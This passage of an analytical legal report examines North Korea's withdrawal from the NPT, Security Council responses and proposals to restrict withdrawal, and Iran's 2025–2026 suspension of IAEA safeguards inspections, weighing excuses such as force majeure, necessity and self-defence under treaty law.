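Kirgis, who reads the notice period as a promise rather than a condition, is less sure that the later date is right. But he also notes that North Korea seems to have relied only on Article X, not on the general law for ending treaties, so it had no separate legal ground for avoiding the three months' notice.

### Whether the reasons sufficed, and whether a state in breach may leave

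Kirgis does not think the validity of the withdrawal depended on whether the United States really planned to attack. Article X leaves that judgement to the withdrawing state, subject at most to good faith.

North Korea's grounds for withdrawal were somewhat better in 2003 than in 1993, because an alleged plan for nuclear attack is closer to the subject of a nuclear treaty than a military exercise is. Its good faith is much more doubtful, since it denied wanting nuclear weapons when it left and tested one in October 2006. Bunn and Rhinelander believe that most or all of the Security Council's permanent members found its reasons inadequate, but the members discussed them in private and China's view is uncertain.

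North Korea had been in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement since 1993, and a secret weapons programme might also have broken the ban in Article II, depending on how far the work had gone. Article X does not limit the right to withdraw to parties in good standing, but one can argue that such a limit is implied and that a state should not profit from its own wrongdoing, so North Korea could not use the right.

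The better view is that a state that has violated the treaty may still withdraw but remains responsible for its violations. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal frees a state from future obligations but does not change the legal situation that arose while it was a party. The United States took this view at the 2005 review conference, where its delegation said that withdrawal "does not absolve a state" of earlier violations, according to a text published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. That position does not imply that violations make withdrawal impossible.

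### A member on paper

NPT conferences have avoided deciding whether North Korea is still a party. When members met in Geneva in the spring of 2003, the chair, the Hungarian diplomat László Molnár, kept North Korea's nameplate himself, because either displaying or removing it would have implied a position on the country's membership. This let the meeting go ahead without a ruling, and later meetings used similar arrangements. The 2010 review conference, the last to agree on a final document, urged North Korea to return to the treaty, which suggests that it had left, but the conference made no formal finding.

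The official count of parties to the treaty suggests that North Korea is still a member. Du Preez and Potter put membership at 188 in April 2003, including North Korea. East Timor, Montenegro and the State of Palestine have joined since. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) gives the total as 191, which adds up only if North Korea is still counted.

The treaty's other members have reasons to leave North Korea's status open. Declaring that it had left might look like accepting its exit and weaken the claim that it still has obligations, while declaring that it remained a party would require them to explain why its notice had failed under a clause that lets each state judge its own reasons for leaving. But because the question remains open, the next state to leave cannot tell from the North Korean case what the other members consider a valid withdrawal.

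Members could not agree on a reference to North Korea's weapons at the treaty's 2026 review conference. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the final draft dropped a paragraph on the country's nuclear programme, apparently because Russia objected. Japan, South Korea and some European states were unhappy about the omission. A list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, includes a joint statement on the North Korean nuclear challenge, dated 15 May and endorsed by the European Union and 86 states parties, fewer than half of the treaty's members.

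### A feared attack and an actual one

North Korea feared an attack in 1993 and 2003, but none had occurred. Evans points out that it still described both withdrawals as self-defence. A state whose nuclear plants have been bombed can cite an event that has already happened, as the wording of the withdrawal clause requires.

The three governments' 1993 answer would also be less persuasive after an attack. It relied on their security assurances about nuclear weapons. Conventional air strikes would not break those assurances, but a bombed country would take little comfort from them, particularly if one of the three governments had done the bombing.

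North Korea's case shows that a state with weaker grounds than an actual attack could leave the treaty without any court or international body ruling that it had no right to. It is not a clear precedent in favour of an attacked state, however. The muted reaction in 2003 could mean that governments accepted a low standard for withdrawal, but division in the Security Council explains it at least as well. An attacked state would have a better legal argument for leaving, though it might also face a less divided Council.

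### The Security Council's slow response

The UN Security Council did not act on the 2003 withdrawal for more than three years. It first met on the matter behind closed doors on 9 April 2003, the day before most governments expected the withdrawal to take effect. China had blocked a critical statement on 8 April. After the meeting, the Council's president, Adolfo Aguilar Zinser of Mexico, told reporters that members were concerned and would follow developments.

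Du Preez and Potter give several reasons for the weak response. China and Russia opposed the Council's involvement, and the war in Iraq had split its members. Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT and was suspected of nuclear dealings with North Korea, held a rotating seat. North Korea had also warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. The United States helped put the subject on the agenda before the deadline but did not press for a decision.

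Bunn and Rhinelander complain that North Korea's 2003 announcement left the Security Council only one day to act. If most observers were right that the full three months' notice applied, the Council had three months and arranged only one meeting in that time. In 1993 it had adopted resolution 825 a month before the withdrawal was due to take effect, but the resolution changed little. More time would not have helped, because the permanent members disagreed about what to do.

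North Korea's nuclear test on 9 October 2006 ended that disagreement for a time. Five days later the Council adopted resolution 1718 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. In it, the Council imposed sanctions, deplored the withdrawal and demanded that North Korea retract it and return to the treaty. The Council also decided that North Korea must abandon its nuclear weapons and act strictly in accordance with the obligations of an NPT party and the terms of its safeguards agreement. This wording let the Council impose the treaty's duties without deciding whether North Korea was still a party.

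The Council repeated its demands in resolution 1874, after a second test in May 2009. Evans reads the instruction to return "at an early date" as an implicit admission that North Korea had left. The demand to retract the announcement is weak evidence that it had not, since a state normally retracts a notice before it takes effect. Neither resolution questioned the legality of North Korea's reasons.

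Evans also considers whether the Council exceeded its powers by telling a sovereign state to rejoin a treaty it had left under the treaty's own terms. Evans finds this objection weak because North Korea had openly admitted to a nuclear weapons programme, which the Council could reasonably treat as a threat to peace. The objection would be stronger if a state left after an attack and showed no sign of building a weapon. But the Council could avoid the problem by ordering inspections directly instead of ordering the state back into the treaty.

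The Council addressed future withdrawals in resolution 1887, adopted at a summit on 24 September 2009. It undertook to consider any notice of withdrawal without delay, including the events that the departing state cited, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment if a buyer left its safeguards agreement, and urged them to require that safeguards continue on whatever they had supplied. These provisions contain weaker versions of most of the ideas that governments and experts had proposed since 2003. The Council did not commit itself to any particular response, and exporters did not have to follow its advice.

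### Proposals to make withdrawal harder

Germany made the most restrictive proposal, at a preparatory meeting in 2004. It wanted NPT members to agree that a state could not withdraw while it "is or is alleged to be" in non-compliance. This would have covered North Korea, but the word "alleged" would let other states block a withdrawal just by making an accusation. The rule would also apply to a state that had been attacked. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance the day before Israel bombed the country, so under Germany's rule Iran could not have cited the bombing as grounds for leaving. Others suggested that a state should have to prove full compliance before it could withdraw, but a government might be unable to do so if its plants were wrecked and inaccessible.

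France argued in 2004 that a country which had obtained nuclear equipment as an NPT member should not be allowed to use it after withdrawing, and should return it. The argument is attractive because suppliers sell such equipment on the understanding that inspectors will monitor it. The United States supported the idea in 2005. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the US representative, Sally Horn, pointed out that the IAEA's Statute already provides for the removal of supplied material from a state that fails to correct a breach.

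But returning equipment would have made little difference to North Korea's bomb. The Soviet Union had supplied a research reactor and trained North Korean scientists, but the plutonium came from a different reactor that North Korea had copied from a published British design. Most of the uranium in its fuel probably came from North Korean mines. Knowledge is even harder to return than equipment. The IAEA reported in 2008 that much of the sensitive information held by the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, including weapon designs, was in electronic form. *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal* (Goldschmidt 2020) cites this as a reason to expect more countries to come within reach of a bomb.

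The European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005), a working paper for that year's review conference, combined several of these ideas. It proposed that a notice of withdrawal trigger urgent consultations among treaty members and an examination by the Security Council, which would consider a special inspection. The departing state would remain liable for earlier violations. It would have to freeze foreign-supplied equipment, with a view to dismantling or returning it under IAEA control, and keep everything it had developed for peaceful purposes under safeguards. The EU also wanted treaty members to confirm that no earlier declaration or letter of intention could shorten the three-month notice period, a rule clearly aimed at North Korea's one-day notice.

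Safeguards that continued after a state left the NPT would address the largest gap. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea withdrew, regards the clause that ends a safeguards agreement when a state leaves the treaty as one of the model agreement's greatest weaknesses (Goldschmidt (2008)). Under that clause, a state can get close to a bomb as a party and then leave, as American officials had warned during the negotiations.

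Goldschmidt has suggested two ways to close this gap. One, in *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Goldschmidt 2006), is a binding Security Council resolution that would apply automatically to any state the IAEA found in non-compliance. It would give inspectors wider powers, suspend the most sensitive nuclear work, and stop the state from leaving the NPT with the benefit of material and equipment it had obtained improperly. The advantage is that Council members would agree on the rule before they knew which ally or rival it would affect, whereas in 1993 and 2003 they had to agree on North Korea. But the permanent members would have to give up much of their freedom to protect friendly governments, which is probably why they have not adopted it.

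Goldschmidt's other method, set out in the Arms Control Association's *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close the Next NPT Loophole* (2015), is to use separate safeguards agreements that cover particular facilities. Agreements of this type predate the NPT and do not expire when a state leaves it. Exporters would require one before delivering any sensitive technology. Goldschmidt thinks it unrealistic to expect a government that has just expelled inspectors to sign a new agreement or return equipment. An agreement signed before delivery would at least give the IAEA a legal claim that survives withdrawal, although inspectors would still need the state's cooperation to enter the facilities.

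These safeguards would suit an attacked state because it could leave the NPT without having to prove its innocence. But they might also be the hardest condition for it to accept, since a government that believes inspections help its enemies choose targets will want above all to be rid of the inspectors, and lasting safeguards would prevent that.

### The objection from sovereignty

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries that includes Iran, has led opposition to such proposals at NPT conferences. Its members argue that Article X gives each state a sovereign right to leave, and that adding conditions by declaration amounts to amending the treaty without following its amendment procedure.

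An amendment under Article VIII needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers and every party then on the IAEA's Board. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that wanted to keep withdrawal easy could decline to ratify. Supporters of tighter rules have therefore looked to conference statements, export contracts and the Security Council instead.

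The objection is strongest against Germany's proposal, which would take the right to withdraw away from some states. It is much weaker against liability for earlier violations, which follows from the general law of treaties, and against conditions that a buyer accepts in an export contract. Security Council orders rest on the UN Charter, which NPT members have also accepted. The objection is moderately strong against the EU's idea of keeping safeguards on everything a state had built for peaceful purposes, because that would include equipment that no supplier had provided and no contract covered.

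Many supporters of tighter rules accept part of the objection. The EU's paper begins by acknowledging the sovereign right to withdraw, and Horn told the 2005 conference that it "remains a sovereign right". Goldschmidt considers the right "impossible to deny" and wants to discourage states from using it. Bunn and Rhinelander go further than most and believe the Council can stop a withdrawal. They also mention that members could voluntarily renounce their right to leave until the next review conference. This would fully respect sovereignty, but the governments most likely to leave would be less willing than others to do it.

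The 2005 conference ended without agreement on any of these proposals. Ford writes that the failure to act since then has "certainly not been due to a lack of ideas". The Vienna Group of Ten, which consists of eleven countries including Australia, Canada and Sweden, was still working on the subject in *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a paper whose full title includes "discouraging withdrawal". The group submitted another paper under the same title in 2025, according to the document list of Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group.

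The 2026 review conference closed on 22 May without a final document, as the previous two had, and so adopted no new rule on withdrawal. The next conference is due in 2031. Until members agree otherwise, a state that wants to leave the treaty is subject to the same clause that North Korea used, and to any response the Security Council can agree on.

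## Iran's suspension of inspections after the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Unlike North Korea, Iran has never given notice of withdrawal from the NPT. It remains a party, but since June 2025 it has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed, and at times out of undamaged sites too. Its government says attacks and threats have made normal inspection impossible. International law excuses states from performing treaty obligations in some emergencies. Whether such an excuse helps Iran depends on whether it applies to obligations owed to the IAEA, which did not carry out the attacks, whether it covers written reports as well as inspections, and how long it lasts.

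### The July 2025 law and the Cairo agreement

The first attacks lasted from 13 to 24 June 2025. The IAEA stopped inspecting when they began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. It later classed 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities as unaffected, including the Bushehr power reactors, and eight as affected. Seven of the eight had held nuclear material, among them the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

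The remaining facility, an enrichment plant at Isfahan, belonged to neither group. Iran had declared it on 12 June, and the IAEA cancelled its first visit when the bombing started. In November 2025 the agency still did not know the plant's precise location or whether it contained uranium.

On 25 June, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July. The law keeps inspectors out until Iran's nuclear sites and scientists are safe and other countries respect its right to peaceful nuclear technology, including enrichment. The Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, decides when these conditions are met. The safety condition is relevant to inspections, but the enrichment condition is a demand on Western governments, and meeting it would not make damaged sites safer to inspect.

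Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, replied that a national law may create obligations at home, but "it cannot do so for the IAEA" (IAEA, 2025). More generally, a state may not cite its own legislation to justify breaking a treaty, so the law explains Iran's conduct but does not excuse it. Iran nevertheless wrote to the agency on 11 November that any cooperation depended on the council's decision.

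Soon after the law took effect, Grossi had proposed a way to restart work. Iran would send updated design information for the bombed plants and a special report on its enriched uranium, and the two sides would then discuss how inspectors could reach the plants. On 30 July the agency reminded Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue. Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 27 and 28 August.

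On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on "practical steps" for resuming safeguards. The text is not public because Grossi regarded it as a document for implementing safeguards (IAEA, 2025), but he has described its main terms. Iran promised to report on the bombed facilities and their material "at the earliest possible time". Inspections of undamaged facilities would continue on advance notice, and technical staff would review the approach to each facility. Iran would follow its new internal procedures, but these steps did not change either side's rights and obligations under the safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*.

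Iran carried out only part of the agreement. Within two days of the signing, the agency announced inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran and seven more inspections at Isfahan. At first Iran allowed only the inspection at the Tehran Research Reactor. By mid-November inspectors had reached seven of the 13 unaffected facilities, but Iran had sent no report on the bombed ones.

On 20 November the Board of Governors passed a resolution urging Iran to comply fully with its safeguards agreement and supply information about its uranium. Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day. Iranian officials had already declared it void but had not formally notified the IAEA. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Araghchi blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation.

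### The letters of early 2026 and the renewed war

On 29 January 2026 the IAEA asked for access to two undamaged places that were due for their annual stocktaking, and repeated its request for reports on the bombed sites. It warned that without this access and these reports it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material.

Iran replied on 2 February that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It added that implementing them would conflict with its "essential security considerations", and that removing the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation. Grossi answered the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on eliminating "perceived threats". He noted that Iran had not responded to his offer to discuss access to the damaged sites.

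The agency had meanwhile seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. On 6 February it asked to inspect the tunnels and the Isfahan enrichment plant, which it had never visited. Iran answered that both had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". Twelve days later the agency offered to examine the plant's design information at an office in Tehran instead of at the site.

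Iran gave inspectors more access to undamaged sites. According to the IAEA, by 27 February they had visited each of these sites at least once since the June attacks, except for an unfinished power plant that contained no nuclear material.

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for a second time. Satellite images showed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Inspectors worked at Bushehr from 1 to 3 June, with Iran's help. They had no access to the other declared facilities in that period, and the IAEA received no information about those facilities.

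Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in Islamabad in mid-June, but that American attacks resumed about three weeks later. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in the week of the Board's September meeting, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

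### What the Board decided

The Board has voted on Iran four times since June 2025.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Main decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and sites |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Urged full compliance and asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Recalled the 2025 finding and rejected unilateral suspension |
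| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

The Board's membership changes once a year, after the General Conference in September, so the same 35 governments were eligible for the last three votes. Over those ten months, votes in favour rose by four and abstentions fell by four. Russia, China and Niger voted against the September resolution.

The June 2026 resolution relied on the June 2025 finding and made no new one, but its American and European sponsors went a little further in a statement published by the UK government. They described Iran's conduct as "further deepening its non-compliance" and considered its cooperation inadequate "even considering the extenuating circumstances". In a September statement, also published by the UK government, they again presented their resolution as a report of the 2025 finding, with "one narrow purpose". Neither the Board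 nor a court has ruled on Iran's excuses individually.

The Board based its finding of non-compliance on Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material. Najafi objected in September that the Board could not make this finding because the IAEA had never reported that Iran diverted nuclear material. But the finding did not depend on diversion, and Article 19 of the safeguards agreement does not require proof of it.

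Iran admitted no inspectors to any facility in the months before the September vote. In the following quarter it admitted them only to Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA told governments on 13 November that it was "increasingly concerned" about the uninspected Isfahan plant.

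At the Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Najafi replied that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, as Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

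### The legal authority each side cites

Grossi based his February letter on Article 3 of the safeguards agreement, which requires Iran and the agency to cooperate to make safeguards work. For the missing report on the bombed sites, the agency relies on Article 68, which covers special reports. It bases its broader statement that Iran cannot suspend implementation "under any circumstances" on the agreement remaining in force, rather than on a specific article.

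In September 2026, Najafi cited Article 61 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, on impossibility of performance, and Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. He argued that no treaty operates "in a legal vacuum" and that Article 31 of the convention requires anyone interpreting the safeguards agreement to read it together with the rest of international law.

The convention covers only treaties between states, but this weakens Iran's argument only slightly. The 1986 convention on treaties with international organisations has identically numbered articles with almost the same wording, and courts treat the core of these rules as customary law. Najafi is also right that safeguards agreements are not exempt from the general law. The IAEA's phrase "under any circumstances" is therefore too broad, unless it means only that none of the recognised grounds applies to Iran.

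But Najafi also told the Board that Iran "has neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations" and was "simply unable to perform them". This is hard to reconcile with the July 2025 law, and with Articles 61 and 62, which provide grounds for suspending or ending a treaty. A state that accepts an obligation but pleads inability to perform it is relying on force majeure, which comes from a different body of rules, the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. These are not binding as a treaty either, but courts often apply them as customary law.

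### Impossibility and force majeure

Article 61 of the Vienna Convention applies only if an object indispensable to carrying out the treaty is lost. If the loss is temporary, the state may only suspend the treaty. The rule does not require the other party to be at fault, so a state could invoke it against the IAEA.

It is difficult to identify the lost object. Destroying a centrifuge hall does not destroy the object of the whole agreement, which applies to nuclear material all over Iran. Most declared facilities were undamaged, and Davenport judges that the highly enriched uranium probably survived too. If some of it is now beyond recovery, Article 11 of the agreement already provides for ending safeguards on it once the agency determines that it is unrecoverable.

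Force majeure suits Iran's case better. It excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes performance "materially impossible". One example in the Commission's commentary is an area devastated by another state's military operations. A collapsed tunnel or a hall full of unexploded bombs could easily qualify. The rule excuses a breach of any international obligation, so it covers duties owed to the IAEA as well as to states.

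A state cannot use this excuse if it caused the emergency. Iran's failure to answer the agency's questions seems too remote a cause of the attacks to rule the excuse out, though Iran's critics could argue otherwise. Israel chose to bomb, even if Iran's failure to explain uranium traces may have given it a motive.

The harder condition for Iran to meet is that performance must be impossible, not just difficult or dangerous. Najafi told the Board in November 2025 that Iran could not safely send even its own technical staff to the bombed sites, which were probably contaminated inside (Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). In February 2026 the IAEA reported the traffic at the Isfahan tunnels and activity at Natanz and Fordow. The agency could not tell what the activity was, and vehicles near an entrance do not prove that anyone went inside. But these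 observations suggest that Iran could by then reach places it had described as inaccessible.

Najafi's best argument is that the IAEA withdrew its inspectors because of the danger. This supports Iran for the days when bombs were falling, but afterwards the agency asked to return and was prepared to accept some risk. In a similar dispute with Iraq in 1980, the agency insisted that it, not the host government, should decide whether an inspection was too dangerous for its staff. Iran can reasonably reply that the agency should not decide alone, because Iranian guides and technicians would share the risk. The inspection at Bushehr in June 2026, about three months into the renewed war, shows that the two sides could settle such questions when Iran was willing.

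Neither excuse justifies the missing reports. A government can write down what it knew about its uranium before the attacks, what it has learned since and what it cannot check. Article 68 requires a special report when a state thinks it may have lost material, so uncertainty is a reason to report. Ukraine sent its first special report, about material it no longer controlled, a day after Russia's invasion. Many governments distinguish between submitting reports and granting access. In *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, Kaifu (2025) acknowledged on Japan's behalf the difficulties at the bombed facilities but still urged Iran to submit the special report without delay.

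The agency also offered to examine design information in a Tehran office. Damage at Isfahan could make a visit there impossible, but Iranian officials could still bring drawings to Tehran.

Force majeure lasts only as long as the obstacle, which may differ from site to site. The excuse was weakest during the eight months between the two wars, when there was time to clear some sites, and became stronger again when the second war began on 28 February 2026. The July 2025 law makes inspections depend on foreign governments accepting Iranian enrichment, a condition that force majeure cannot justify. The Arms Control Association reports that after the September 2026 vote Pezeshkian said Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. If a political deal would be enough to let inspectors in, physical impossibility cannot be the only reason for keeping them out.

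### Fundamental change of circumstances

If Article 62 applied, Iran could go further and suspend the whole agreement, including its duty to report. Article 62 also requires no fault by the IAEA. Iran would have to show that an unforeseen change had removed an essential basis of consent and radically transformed its remaining duties.

Iran has a fair argument about consent. It accepted inspections in 1974 under a legal order that forbids armed attack, and it could argue that no government would agree to describe its nuclear sites in detail if it expected another NPT member to bomb them. Resolutions adopted by the IAEA's General Conference support this view, treating "any armed attack on and threat against nuclear facilities devoted to peaceful purposes" as a violation of the UN Charter and the agency's Statute. Grossi cited these resolutions on the first day of the June 2025 attacks.

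The other conditions are harder to meet. The parties foresaw abnormal situations to some extent, since Article 76(d) of the agreement provides for "unusual circumstances" that restrict access. The change must also make performance essentially different from what the state originally undertook, as the International Court of Justice held in a 1973 fisheries dispute between Britain and Iceland. The content of Iran's duties has not changed very much. Counting uranium in a wrecked plant is slower and more dangerous than in a working one, but it is the same task, and preparing an inventory report has changed even less.

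The argument would also justify too much. If the attacks had removed the basis of the whole agreement, Iran would have had no duty to admit inspectors to Bushehr or the Tehran laboratories, yet it repeatedly admitted them and described this as cooperation under the agreement. A suspension on this ground could in principle last as long as the changed circumstances did. Iran treats the threat of attack as one of them, and that threat has no obvious end.

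### Necessity and the fear of another attack

Iran's reference to "essential security considerations" comes closest to the excuse of necessity. Necessity allows a state to break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and if it does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community. Unlike force majeure, necessity can excuse a deliberate refusal, whether to submit a report or to allow an inspection.

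The danger was real, as the United States and Israel attacked twenty-five days after Grossi wrote of "perceived threats". In a note to governments dated 8 June 2026, Iran (2026) quoted the American president as saying of its nuclear material on 7 June that "we'll take it out and destroy it". A list of the places where Iran keeps its enriched uranium would help anyone planning to do that.

Iran also has some reason to doubt that such a list would remain secret. The agency must protect confidential information, but it publishes a good deal about Iran. Its report of 27 February 2026, which identified the Isfahan tunnels as a store for highly enriched uranium, became public within a week, though commercial satellite images already showed the traffic there. In November, Iran complained about an American reward offer for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes.

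However, secrecy would have to be the only way to meet this danger, and Iran had less drastic options. Iran could have reported quantities and chemical forms first and held back exact locations until the bombing stopped. It could have asked to show its records to a few inspectors without handing over copies. The agency had offered from the start to take Iran's security concerns into account.

Other states also have an essential interest at stake. The IAEA has lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, and safeguards exist mainly to prevent governments from acquiring such material in secret.

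The International Court of Justice set out the limits of necessity in 1997, in a case between Hungary and Slovakia about dams on the Danube. It held that the state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. Necessity can excuse a state from performing a treaty during an emergency, but the duty to perform returns as soon as the emergency ends. Under this test, Iran could have justified withholding some locations for a few weeks in June 2025 and again during the heavy fighting of 2026, but it has withheld the entire report for about seventeen months.

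### Self-defence

Article 14 of the International Law Commission's articles on war and treaties allows a state to suspend a treaty in lawful self-defence, but Iran can invoke it against the IAEA only by analogy.

Article 14 also applies only to a state acting in self-defence. The United States told the Security Council in June 2025 that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, and Israel presented its attack as a response to an imminent threat from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. If they were right, Iran had no right of self-defence against the strikes and cannot rely on the article. Many international lawyers reject their case because they read the UN Charter as permitting force only against an armed attack that has begun or is about to begin, and they do not regard a uranium stockpile as either. The Arms Control Association, which faults Iran for withholding access, calls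 the June 2025 strikes illegal. The General Conference's resolutions also support that view, though Israel and the United States would answer that Iran's facilities were not "devoted to peaceful purposes".

Even if the strikes were unlawful, Iran would have to show how performing the agreement interfered with its defence. An inspection near an air-defence battery might reveal something useful to an attacker, and a military base might be unable to receive foreigners safely during a raid. Those are reasons to change the time or route of a visit, but Iran would find it much harder to explain how a confidential account of damaged uranium stores would stop it from defending itself. Iran also cannot claim that uncertainty about the uranium helps to deter its enemies, because it would then be using the material as a potential weapon, which it denies doing.

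The Commission's articles on state responsibility also recognise self-defence as an excuse. The commentary leaves open how far this excuse applies to third parties, which would include the IAEA. Under either text, the excuse lasts no longer than the need for defence. It could apply while Iran was fighting in June 2025 and for much of 2026, but it could hardly apply in the months between, when Iran feared an attack but was not under one.

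### Countermeasures and material breach

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act by which an injured state presses a wrongdoer to stop or make amends. Iran may have the right to take countermeasures against the United States and Israel if their attacks were unlawful. It cannot direct them at the IAEA, because a countermeasure does not excuse a breach of duties owed to a party that did no wrong. The same rule applies to the other NPT members, to which Iran also owes its promise to accept safeguards.

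Iran's termination of the Cairo agreement looked like retaliation for the Board's vote that day. But a resolution asking a state to perform its existing duties is not a wrongful act, so it cannot justify a countermeasure. Even a valid countermeasure would have to end once the other side remedied its breach, and it would have to be reversible as far as possible. Reversibility is a particular problem with safeguards, because the agency may never be able to fully repair a gap of a year or more in its knowledge.

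A party may suspend or end a treaty for material breach when the other party violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The other party to Iran's safeguards agreement is the IAEA, which Najafi accused of being the first to suspend verification, of biased reporting and of acting "as if nothing had happened" after the attacks. The agency's withdrawal for safety reasons is a weak example of a breach, since the bombing put its inspectors in danger and the agency later asked to resume the work. The agreement contains no duty to condemn an attacker. It does require the agency to protect secret information, so it would be much more serious if Iran could prove that agency staff had passed such information to the attackers.

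Iran could instead accuse the United States of a material breach of the NPT, perhaps arguing that bombing enrichment plants violates the right to peaceful nuclear technology in Article IV. Under the Vienna Convention, a state specially affected by a breach may suspend a multilateral treaty between itself and the state responsible. That would not suspend Iran's duties to the other members or its separate agreement with the IAEA.

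American responsibility for the strikes could also limit the complaints the United States can make against Iran. In the *Chorzów Factory* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state cannot complain about another's failure to perform an obligation if its own illegal act prevented the performance. If the strikes were unlawful, the United States should not be able to rely on Iran's failure to open a tunnel that American bombs had blocked. Other states, such as Japan or Canada, and the IAEA could still do so. Even the United States could complain about the missing reports, because the bombing did not prevent Iran from writing them.

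### The effect of Iran's own cooperation

Under the Commission's Article 12, a state can lose the right to suspend a treaty by accepting that it continues to operate. By analogy, the Cairo agreement weakens any claim that the June 2025 attacks entitled Iran to suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran signed the Cairo agreement more than two months after the ceasefire. The agreement left Iran's safeguards obligations unchanged and included a promise to report on the bombed sites. Iran later terminated it, but that does not undo Iran's acceptance that the safeguards agreement was still in operation.

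The attacks of February 2026 were new facts, so Iran could make a new claim from that date, but it has weakened that claim too. Inspectors were back at Bushehr within about three months, and in September Najafi denied that Iran had suspended anything. None of this weakens a plea of force majeure, because a state that makes one accepts that the treaty is in force.

Iran's distinction between damaged and undamaged sites counts partly in its favour. A government acting in good faith under force majeure would open the sites it could and explain why it had to keep the rest closed. Iran did roughly this, though slowly, between September 2025 and February 2026. Najafi made this point to the Board in June 2026, citing the agency's own figures (Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer*). Iran's later conduct helps its case less, because in the months before September 2026 it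 admitted no inspectors, even to sites it had opened earlier.

If Iran claimed a legal suspension for the bombed sites alone, Article 11, the rule on suspending part of a treaty, would be an obstacle. It allows a state to suspend some clauses and keep others, but it does not obviously allow a state to apply the same clauses at one site and not at another. The IAEA also agreed to cover all of Iran's nuclear material, and a partial suspension would leave it checking a power reactor while the uranium closest to weapons grade went unexamined. Article 11 rules out partial suspension when it would be unjust to hold the other party to the rest of the agreement, as it would be here.

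### An agreement written for peacetime

Iran's remaining argument is that its safeguards agreement was written for peacetime and needs revision. Najafi told the Board in November 2025 that there was no precedent for inspections after such an attack. In August 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until a protocol for wartime conditions was approved, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

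The scale of the problem is new. Iraq in 1981 had about 12 kg of highly enriched fuel to show inspectors at one bombed research centre, while Iran has several wrecked plants and thousands of kilograms of enriched uranium. But Iraq is still a partial precedent, and the agreement is more flexible than Iran suggests. The two sides can make special arrangements under Article 76(d), and they can also change the technical arrangements attached to the agreement without amending the agreement itself.

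Iran may also ask for a formal amendment. The IAEA's model agreement requires the parties to consult on an amendment if either asks, but both must consent to any change. Until both agree, the existing text applies, so a request for an amendment does not justify suspending compliance.

The agency has proposed largely the same sequence since July 2025. Iran would send its report, the two sides would use it to agree how inspectors could safely check each site, and the inspectors would then go in. In its November 2026 report, the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards restoring access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This approach addresses much of Iran's objection, since Iran would not have to open every damaged building at once.

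The Cairo agreement had also given Iran a procedure of this kind. Najafi says the United States and its European partners made it useless by bringing the November 2025 resolution. The resolution soured relations, but Iran could still have sent the report it had promised ten weeks earlier.

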